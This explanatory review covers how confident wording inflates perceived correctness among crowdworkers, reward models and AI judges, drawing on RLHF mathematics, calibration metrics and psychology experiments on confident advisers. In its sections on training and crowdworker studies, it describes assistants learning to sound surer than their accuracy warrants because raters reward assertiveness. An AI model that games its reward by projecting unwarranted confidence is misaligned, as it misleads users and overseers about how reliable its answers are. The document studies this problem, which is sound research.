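# How a confident tone raises perceived correctness in human, reward-model and AI-judge ratings

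## What raters, reward models and AI judges are asked to score

Developers train and test AI assistants by scoring their answers. The scorer can be a person (a rater), a neural network that has learned to predict people's choices (a reward model), or a second language model that follows a grading instruction (an AI judge). For a factual question, the score should depend mostly on whether the answer is right, but a scorer that cannot easily check the fact may go by how sure the answer sounds. If these scores are used in training, the assistant can end up sounding surer than its accuracy warrants.

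One question is enough to show the problem. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use the capital of Mauritania, which is Nouakchott. A plausible wrong answer would be Nouadhibou, another large city in the country. An assistant can give either name with or without a hedge, which makes four replies:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "It's Nouakchott." | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." |
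| Wrong | "It's Nouadhibou." | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou." |

A weakener, or hedge, is a phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", while a strengthener signals certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Both are confidence markers, which linguists call "epistemic markers". An answer without any marker is a plain statement. Each row of the table is a matched pair, meaning two versions of an answer that differ only in their markers.

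An experiment that compares only strengthened answers with hedged ones cannot separate a liking for emphasis from a dislike of hedging. A rater who prefers "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott" likes emphasis, while one who prefers "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" dislikes hedging. Someone could easily have one of these preferences without the other.

Deciding what counts as a marker takes some judgement. Zhou and colleagues read answers that GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models gave in 2023 and compiled 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which coded an earlier list of such phrases, classes "Wikipedia says it's" as a weakener, alongside "Apparently it's" and "Presumably it's". That makes sense if the speaker is passing on a claim without vouching for it, but many readers would probably find the mention of Wikipedia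 reassuring. So it helps to have a separate word, assertiveness, for how confident a whole text sounds to a reader, whichever words it uses.

Stated confidence is a number or level that a model attaches to its own answer, such as "Confidence: 8". In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) obtain it by prompting models to rate their answers from 0 to 10. Researchers can also read a kind of confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, but a rater normally sees only the text.

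### How a choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for turning such judgements into model behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gives a preference pair for every two answers, with the higher-ranked answer labelled chosen and the other rejected, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

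The InstructGPT raters judged more than correctness. Their guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness came first during the collection of training data, but OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it for the final evaluations. A ranking combines everything the rater noticed into one judgment, so tone can affect it without the rater intending it to. A slight preference for confident wording would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement, because the raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons and most comparisons had only one rater.

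Instructions to raters may lead a model to hedge too much as well as too little. OpenAI had told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved.

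The next step is to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

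P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to minimise this loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the loss, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If hedged answers lose slightly more often than they win, the network lowers its loss by scoring them slightly lower, whatever the raters' reasons were.

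Finally the developer trains the assistant itself, which the literature calls the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces text that the reward model overrates, so the quantity to maximise includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

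KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β controls how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a developer can optimize the same objective without a separate reward model by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, so a bias in the pairs reaches the policy with either method.

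### How a slight preference can grow

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give and which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates:

best probability of an answer = its starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. We can use this formula to work out what effect a small preference among raters would have at the optimum. The following numbers are invented.

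Suppose that raters who compare matched pairs pick the plain version over the hedged one 55 times in 100. Under Bradley–Terry, this is a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the starting model hedges 30% of its answers, and that hedged and plain answers are otherwise equally good. Dividing the formula for hedged answers by the formula for plain ones cancels Z and shows that training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−0.20/β). The starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.13, so the odds fall to 0.058 and the trained model hedges roughly 5% of its answers.

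| β | Multiplier on the odds of hedging | Hedged answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | under 1% |

With β at 1, the multiplier is 45/55, and the policy shifts about as much as the raters lean. With β at 0.1, it is 45/55 raised to the tenth power, or about 0.13, so a preference that hardly anyone would notice in the rating data removes most of the hedges.

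Real training may not reach this optimum, because it runs for a limited number of steps, the reward model only estimates the gap, and hedged answers usually differ from plain ones in more than the hedge. The size of β also means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. There is still reason to expect training to find this shortcut, because a model can drop a hedge from any answer but can give the right capital only if it has learned it.

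### Where AI judges replace people

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and language models can replace people both in labelling preference pairs and in grading finished models. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which people write only a rubric and a language model generates the preference data from it. To grade finished models, Leng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare some of their models' answers with reference answers.

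Tone can affect some of these jobs more than others. A judge with the reference answer in its prompt can check whether "Nouakchott" matches. A judge without one has to rely on what it has learned about Mauritania and on how the answer sounds. Reward models are also used well beyond RLHF. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mentions filtering training data and picking the best of several sampled answers. In the second use, a bias against hedging changes which answer is picked without any further training.

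### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that about 30% of the cases to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.3 should turn out to be true. Likewise, about 80% of the answers a calibrated assistant gives at 80% confidence should be right.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) is to sort predictions into bins of equal width by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. ECE is the mean of the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

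| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 points, or 0.12. If training teaches this model to state 90% every time because high numbers score well, its accuracy is still 68 in 100, but its ECE rises to 0.22.

ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so the model's overconfidence at 90% and its underconfidence at 50% both add to the total. A low ECE also does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the model stated 68%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a user would not know which answers to check. Leng and colleagues therefore also report AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.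 *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure always comes from a finite sample. ECE also requires numbers, so to apply it to hedges, someone has to decide what probability "maybe" stands for.

### What counts as an error of judgement

To call a scorer biased we need some idea of what an unbiased one would do, and there are two candidates.

The simpler standard is that both members of a matched pair should get the same score, whatever their markers, because they make the same claim. Fein and colleagues use a similar standard for length, under which a reward model should prefer the right solution to a school maths problem over a wrong one equally often, whether the right solution is concise or padded.

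For hedging, though, they set a ranking instead of asking for indifference. A plain right answer should come first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. They use this ranking to test recent reward models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has the same ranking, with "no answer" between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one. In one of its examples, a user asks for MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a computer derives from a text. For the hash of "hello", an assistant complies if it states the correct string, but adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue. For the hash of "gremlin", which a model is unlikely to have memorised, an incorrect string after "I believe it's" is a violation, and OpenAI rates the same string without the hedge as worse.

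The argument for the ordering is that people act on the wording. A hedge on a wrong answer may lead the reader to check it, while a hedge on a right answer wastes some of the reader's time. The ordering also rewards hedging on uncertain answers. If a hedge loses one point on a right answer and gains one on a wrong answer, hedging raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. With a larger penalty for unhedged wrong answers, hedging also raises the expected score on some answers that are more likely right than wrong. Under indifference, a model gains nothing by hedging in the right places. But indifference seems the better standard if the score is only meant to measure accuracy, as in a test of knowledge, where a second measure can cover calibration.

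The standards agree on some comparisons and conflict on others:

| Comparison | Indifference | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plain against right and hedged | Equal | Plain wins |
| Right and hedged against wrong and plain | Right wins | Right wins |
| Wrong and hedged against wrong and plain | Equal | Hedged wins |

The two standards conflict most seriously on wrong answers. A scorer that rates "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou" above "It's Nouadhibou" is biased under indifference but correct under the ordering. On right answers, preferring the plain version breaks indifference but fits the ordering, so the 55-to-45 split in the earlier example could be a bias or good judgement, depending on which answers it came from. A scorer fails both standards if it prefers the plain version of a wrong answer or rates a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one. Fein and colleagues allow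 ties in their ordering, so a scorer that ignored markers entirely would still satisfy it, whereas OpenAI's ranking has no ties.

All of this assumes that the scorer can tell which answer is right, so Fein and colleagues limit their ordering to reward models with some capability on the task. A rater who has never heard of Nouakchott can't tell. If assistants hedge more often when they are wrong, a hedge is evidence against the answer, and such a rater can reasonably mark the answer down for it.

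## Why people believe confident advisers

A rater who can't tell which answer is correct is in much the same position as a client choosing between two stockbrokers. Psychologists studied such choices long before people rated chatbots. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave the name "confidence heuristic" to people's apparent tendency to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

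Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, each of whom gave the probability that various stocks would rise. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of 24, but one was about 15 points surer. For example, the extreme adviser gave 80% when the moderate one gave 65%. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, according to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each adviser had made, although both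 had made the same number.

Students may also have preferred the extreme adviser because they judged the advisers by who was closer on each stock. Suppose, to simplify, that the moderate adviser always gives 75% to the direction both predict and the extreme adviser always gives 90%. The extreme adviser is closer on the 18 stocks where they are right, and the moderate adviser is closer on the 6 where they are wrong, so a student counting this way would put the extreme adviser ahead by 18 to 6. The moderate adviser has the lower average squared error, 0.19 against 0.21, because that measure counts large misses more heavily. Sah and colleagues raise a version of this objection, and add that the students apparently had no money at stake in their choice and may not have paid much attention to the record.

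### When confidence is good evidence

The heuristic can be entirely sensible. Imagine 100 answers, of which 60 are right. The speakers sound sure on 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones:

| | Sounds sure | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Share right | 75% | 33% | 60% |

A listener who knows nothing about the subject should give a confident answer a 75% chance of being right and a hedged one 33%. These figures follow from Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer is right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Confidence is twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds to 3, a 75% chance. Hedging is a third as common among right answers as among wrong ones (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to 0.5, a 33% chance.

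Speakers' overall accuracy matters as well as their tone. If the same speakers were right 90% of the time, a confident answer would be right 95% of the time and a hedged one 75%. A listener who treats every hedge as a sign of error would be wrong about most hedged answers.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, in *The benefits of knowing what you know* (2008), argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have nothing else to go on, and stop assuming this once they can see how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Sah and colleagues point out that advisers in earlier experiments expressed the confidence they actually felt, which often went with accuracy, so people may have been rational to follow it.

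Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether people who know more sound more confident and are therefore more persuasive. They paid pairs of people to identify a target after conferring, and gave only one member of each pair strong information about it. The first experiment, which used faces, supported this idea, and the second, which used geometric shapes, found a much larger effect. According to the game theory described in The Conversation's popular account, *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, listeners end up believing the right answers if everyone sounds as sure as they are and listeners are swayed in proportion. In these experiments, however, the members of each pair had common interests, so neither had anything to gain by bluffing.

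### When speakers learn to sound sure

Someone with a wrong answer does have something to gain. In the example, switching from a hedge to a confident tone raises the listener's belief from 33% to 75%, at no cost unless the listener finds out. If listeners reward confidence and speakers adapt, the figures behind the 75% change:

| Sounds sure on right / wrong answers | Confident answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
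|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 75% | 33% |
| 95% / 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 100% / 100% | 60% | none left |

In the last row, every answer sounds sure, so tone carries no information and a confident answer is right 60% of the time, the same as answers overall. A listener who still uses the old rule gives it a 75% chance of being right, which is 15 points too high. The middle row shows that as bluffing spreads, the few remaining hedges become stronger evidence of error, so a speaker who honestly hedges on a right answer loses more credibility than before.

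Courts have had trouble with witnesses whose confidence someone else had raised. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigating officer might once have shown a witness a lineup made up only of suspects and, after the witness hesitantly chose one, said that the choice was clearly right. The praise would make the witness sound surer without adding to what they remembered, and by the trial the jury would see an honest person making a confident identification.

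*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert if they lower their average confidence and vary it more. This fits the arithmetic above, since a tone that never changes cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper also finds that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested something close to the opposite: students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, leaned more towards the extreme adviser. Thoughtful raters may therefore not be immune to a confident tone.

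### When errors come to light

The best-known evidence that people don't simply believe whoever sounds confident comes from mock testimony. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. As Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions, the witness made a visible error, placing a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim had.

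Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the testimony contained no error, but preferred the uncertain witness when it did. An uncertain witness who made an error was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. A second experiment showed the same reversal within one group of 103 participants, who first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, then switched to the other after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The first experiment had only about a dozen readers per version, so its exact pattern is somewhat uncertain.

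Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, replicated and extended the 2008 work by MacCoun and colleagues in two preregistered online experiments, with 108 and 109 participants. Two witnesses disagreed about who had caused a crash but identified the same passenger, one confidently and the other not. Participants chose whom to believe at the start, again after learning whether the identification was right, and a third time after learning how good the evidence for it had been. These are the shares who believed the confident witness:

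| | At the start | After learning the truth | After learning the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses wrong, good evidence | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Both witnesses right, poor evidence | 65% | 74% | 49% |

In the first row, the passenger turned out to have an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver, which made the mistake forgivable. In the second, camera footage showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face, so their correct answers were guesses. The participants evidently cared whether the confidence was justified as well as whether the claim was true. In the first experiment, though, the confident witness's credibility fell from 4.38 out of 6 to 2.67 and recovered only to 4.07.

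Pozzi and Mazzarella explain the pattern by treating confidence as a commitment. A speaker who sounds sure invites trust and stakes their reputation on being right, which gives them a reason not to bluff. On this account, confidence is informative partly because someone may later discover that the speaker was wrong.

Overconfident people do not always lose their advantage when others see them perform poorly. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner, such as voice or posture. Both kinds of confidence helped at first. After participants saw poor performance, they rated verbally overconfident people below cautious people, but still rated those who had only acted confident above cautious people. That advantage disappeared when the display was clearly tied to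 a claim that could turn out false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since a loud voice does not correspond to an exact percentage.

A written answer can't convey confidence through posture, but it can sound assertive without any words that express certainty. Readers might forgive an error in a smooth, unhedged paragraph more easily than an error that follows "I'm 100% certain", but the experiments did not test this kind of text.

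### Free, missing and costly feedback

Sah and colleagues suspected that Price and Stone's results differed from those of the witness experiments because the adviser's accuracy was easier to judge in one case than in the other. In their own experiments, participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, spreading their confidence over ten-pound bands. They then received advice such as "65% confident" for one band, from an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could revise their guess. More accurate guesses earned more tickets for a $100 prize. Confident advisers gave an average confidence of 95% and unconfident ones 30%, and each adviser was either right on five photographs in a row or wrong on all five.

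In the first study 184 participants, mostly students, learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. The researchers also measured persuasion, as the distance a participant moved towards the advice divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of 20 pounds, or 0.75. Accurate advisers were much more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), but the researchers detected no effect of confidence on persuasion.

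The second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. One group learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, another learned nothing, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a photograph could earn at most two. Persuasion came out as follows:

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
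| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the first row could easily be chance, while the other two were statistically significant. Without feedback, the advisers' actual accuracy had no effect, since participants moved as far towards wrong advice (0.79) as towards right advice (0.77). Relying on confidence was still reasonable. Someone with a worse photograph and no other information should move further towards advice given with 95% confidence than with 30%, because confidence normally goes with accuracy, a link the experimenters had removed.

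Without feedback, participants were also much more cautious when rating an adviser than when revising their own estimates. They rated the confident and accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54, compared with 4.41 when they could see that the advice was right. But they moved their estimates about as far in both cases (0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it).

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on human checks is that participants bought feedback for only 13% of photographs when the adviser was confident, compared with about 32% when the adviser was unconfident. The experimenters assigned the adviser's confidence at random, so the drop in checking is an effect of tone. Among participants who never bought feedback, persuasion was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unconfident ones, while among buyers there was no difference. The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker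 evidence, because participants chose which group to be in.

### Uncertainty that people accept

None of these studies included a plain statement alongside the confident and unconfident versions, so they cannot show whether people liked the confidence or disliked the doubt. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, come closer to answering this by separating advisers' doubt about themselves from uncertainty in their advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and rated it or chose between two advisers. They judged advisers who were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, as earlier work would predict. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another, and when they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser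 whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions that people did, however, dislike it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports a larger set of experiments on how people use such advice. Across 12 preregistered studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports results, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, some read that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance the total would fall between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit the forecast or their own guess for a bonus. In all but one study, those who saw the interval were at least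 slightly more likely to follow the advice, though not every difference was statistically significant.

This seems to conflict with the weight-guessing experiments, where advisers who gave an exact figure of 30% lost influence. The way they stated their confidence may explain some of the conflict. If an adviser's uncertainty follows a bell curve, being 30% sure of a ten-pound band is about the same as being 75% sure of a thirty-pound band around the same centre, but an adviser who says the first sounds like they don't know, while one who says the second sounds fairly competent. Gaertig and Simmons also suggest that an interval lets people test their own guess, because a guess outside it starts to look unreasonable.

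This is only partly encouraging for AI answers. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" closely resembles the wording that people penalised, and a stated confidence level is closer to what they accepted. But nobody can know the score of a game before it is played, so giving a range shows good sense. A capital city can be looked up, so a reader may take a 70% chance as a sign that the speaker should have checked.

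### Whether the rater can check

Two kinds of feedback protect a listener from false confidence, and someone rating AI answers may lack both. The first is being able to check the answer. A grader with a reference answer can do this immediately, but a crowdworker with only the text has to search, which takes time and may earn nothing extra. The crowdworker's situation resembles the condition in which people could buy feedback, where they checked confident advice less than half as often. The parallel is imperfect because that feedback came only after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Still, if raters behave similarly, they are most likely to miss the errors that sound confident.

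The second is learning, over many answers, how often a given speaker's confidence is justified. This takes some skill even when the information is available. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, found that adults discredited badly calibrated informants, while children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy but ignored calibration. A rater who scores unlabelled answers from several models and is never told which were right cannot learn this. The rater might notice hedges becoming rarer, as they would if a model moved from the first row of the bluffing table to the second, where hedged answers fall from 36 in 100 to 11. But a model that had become more accurate would also hedge less, so without knowing which answers were right, the rater cannot tell whether the model is bluffing more or has improved.

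## Crowdworkers and assertive model answers

In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether crowdworkers report fewer errors in AI answers written in a confident tone. The models they used are now three years old, but the experiment is still the most direct test of how tone affects the error counts developers collect from crowdworkers.

### What goes into an overall score

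In their first study, they examined what a single quality score captures, using 900 texts from three tasks: summarising a news article, writing a product description from a specification, and answering a "how to" question. Four models wrote most of the texts (MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct, and Cohere's Command 6B and 52B), and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text had each of ten errors: harmful content, poor fluency, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal, bad formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction.

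The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors:

predicted score = constant − (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + … + w₁₀ × error₁₀)

Each error counts as 1 if the raters marked it and 0 if they did not, so each weight w is the expected drop in score when that error is present. The weights come from a Lasso regression, which penalises their total size and so sets a weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors had non-zero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four errors each occurred in under 1% of texts, so their zero weights don't show that raters tolerate errors such as harmful content.

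There is a good case that factual error has a low weight because raters don't notice errors, rather than because they don't mind them. Raters agreed with one another less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and noise in the error marks weakens their link with the scores however much people care about accuracy. The instructions told the error raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p for each pair of texts at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for every kind of error on the list.

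Raters' general impression of a text also affected their answers about its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored this text below the one it was paired with over 97% of the time, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though an irrelevant text has no reason to contain more false statements.

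### Making the models sound surer

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues added one of four hidden instructions to the prompt, or none as a baseline. The instructions were to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well; to use simple language; or to use complex language. They also replaced the reference texts with outputs from Llama 2 13B Chat. The study had 1,500 texts and 7,200 annotations. A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions changed how assertive and complex the texts seemed.

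The instructions might also have changed how many errors the texts really contained, so the three researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. These are the shares of texts with an error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
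| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Compared with the researchers, crowdworkers undercounted factual errors by 5.4 percentage points in the cautious texts, 16.1 in the baseline texts and 22.3 in the assertive texts. They reported 57% as many errors as the researchers in cautious texts, 21% in baseline texts and 9% in assertive texts. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts and the fewest in the cautious ones, while crowdworkers reported the opposite.

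Language complexity made much less difference than assertiveness. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers found factual errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively. Crowdworkers missed most factual errors whatever the style, but the share they reported changed noticeably only with the models' assertiveness.

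### How much of the gap is due to tone

Hosking and colleagues designed the experiment and also supplied the "true" error rates, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They may have been stricter than any ordinary rater, but strictness alone can't produce this pattern. If crowdworkers had reported a fixed 21% of the errors the researchers found, their figures would have risen from about 2.6% for cautious texts to 5.2% for assertive ones. Instead, they fell from 7.1% to 2.2%. Tone could have had no effect on crowdworkers only if cautious texts contained roughly three times as many errors as assertive ones, but the researchers found half as many.

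The researchers' own percentages come from few texts. They are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be chance, so it would be unwise to conclude that assertive instructions make models less accurate. The crowdworkers' figures look wrong even on the weaker claim that assertive texts were not much more accurate than cautious ones.

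The way the researchers combined ratings probably made the undercount look larger. In the first study, they took the majority view of four raters and counted a tie as half an error, and the second had a similar set-up. If each rater had a 25% chance of noticing an error in a plain text and a 15% chance in an assertive one, this method would record about 16% of errors in the plain texts and 6% in the assertive ones. Individual raters would therefore miss fewer errors than the table suggests, and tone would have a proportionally smaller effect on each of them. Developers who take a majority vote would still get the distorted counts.

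A more serious problem is that the texts also differed in content. One prompt asked how to make sloe gin. With no added instruction, Command 52B gave a recipe with cinnamon and cloves. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a different one, in which the berries simmer for ten minutes. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could fault this last text regardless of its tone. The researchers also noticed that cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

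The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% of texts to 24%, and the main analysis left refusals out. If models refused mainly on the harder prompts, the remaining cautious texts would answer easier questions, which could explain why the researchers found so few errors in them. Hosking and colleagues also published the figures with refusals included and say their conclusions hardly change.

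Despite these problems, it seems safe to conclude that crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors even in ordinary texts, and that they reported fewer errors as the texts became more assertive. The experiment can't show that confidence markers alone caused the drop, because the cautious texts also had weaker content, and raters who think badly of a text tend to find more errors in it, as the off-topic texts showed.

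### Assertiveness, quality scores and Llama 2

Texts that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. The researchers ask whether assertiveness raises the score or good texts simply sound more assertive. The correlation is consistent with either explanation, and also with a third property, such as useful detail, making a text seem both better and more assertive.

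The link is harder to interpret because raters gave a single answer for how "assertive and persuasive" each text was. A third of the tasks were product descriptions, which are meant to persuade, so on those tasks the raters were partly measuring quality twice. The hidden instructions give slightly better evidence, because the researchers controlled them. Cautious texts got the lowest quality scores, and assertive texts scored slightly higher than the baseline. This suggests that raters penalized caution more than they rewarded assertiveness, but the cautious texts were often worse answers too.

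If tone raises scores, RLHF should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this by plotting quality against assertiveness for each model. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Command 52B sounded the least assertive. It was also trained on preference scores, but did not generate new answers for a reward model to score during training.

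The researchers rightly call this preliminary. The two models differed in size, training data and developer, and only one had gone through that kind of RLHF. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, the company whose model came out as the most humble. In the sloe gin example, Llama 2's ordinary answer warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and suggested buying an alternative, which does not sound overconfident. The comparison is a reason to test the effect of RLHF on otherwise identical models, but it doesn't establish that effect.

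### When only the wording changes

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied tone by changing individual words, which avoided most of the differences in content. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the rest. They then assigned a tone at random: hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral, or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

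| Tone | Flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced error reports but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Error reports fell 6.5 points from neutral to confident wording, compared with a 3.4-point difference between hedged and neutral. Emphasis therefore seems to matter more than hedging here, although the neutral version could still contain mild hedges such as "likely".

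Park and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages appear to include intact reasoning, because participants flagged about 58% of the flawed chains on average, well above any figure in the first column. Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Disagreement had the opposite effect, with people reporting errors in 27% of intact chains when the verdict went against the benchmark's label and in 4% when it matched. These were moral judgments, which raters can't settle by looking up a fact, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual questions, such as those about capital cities.

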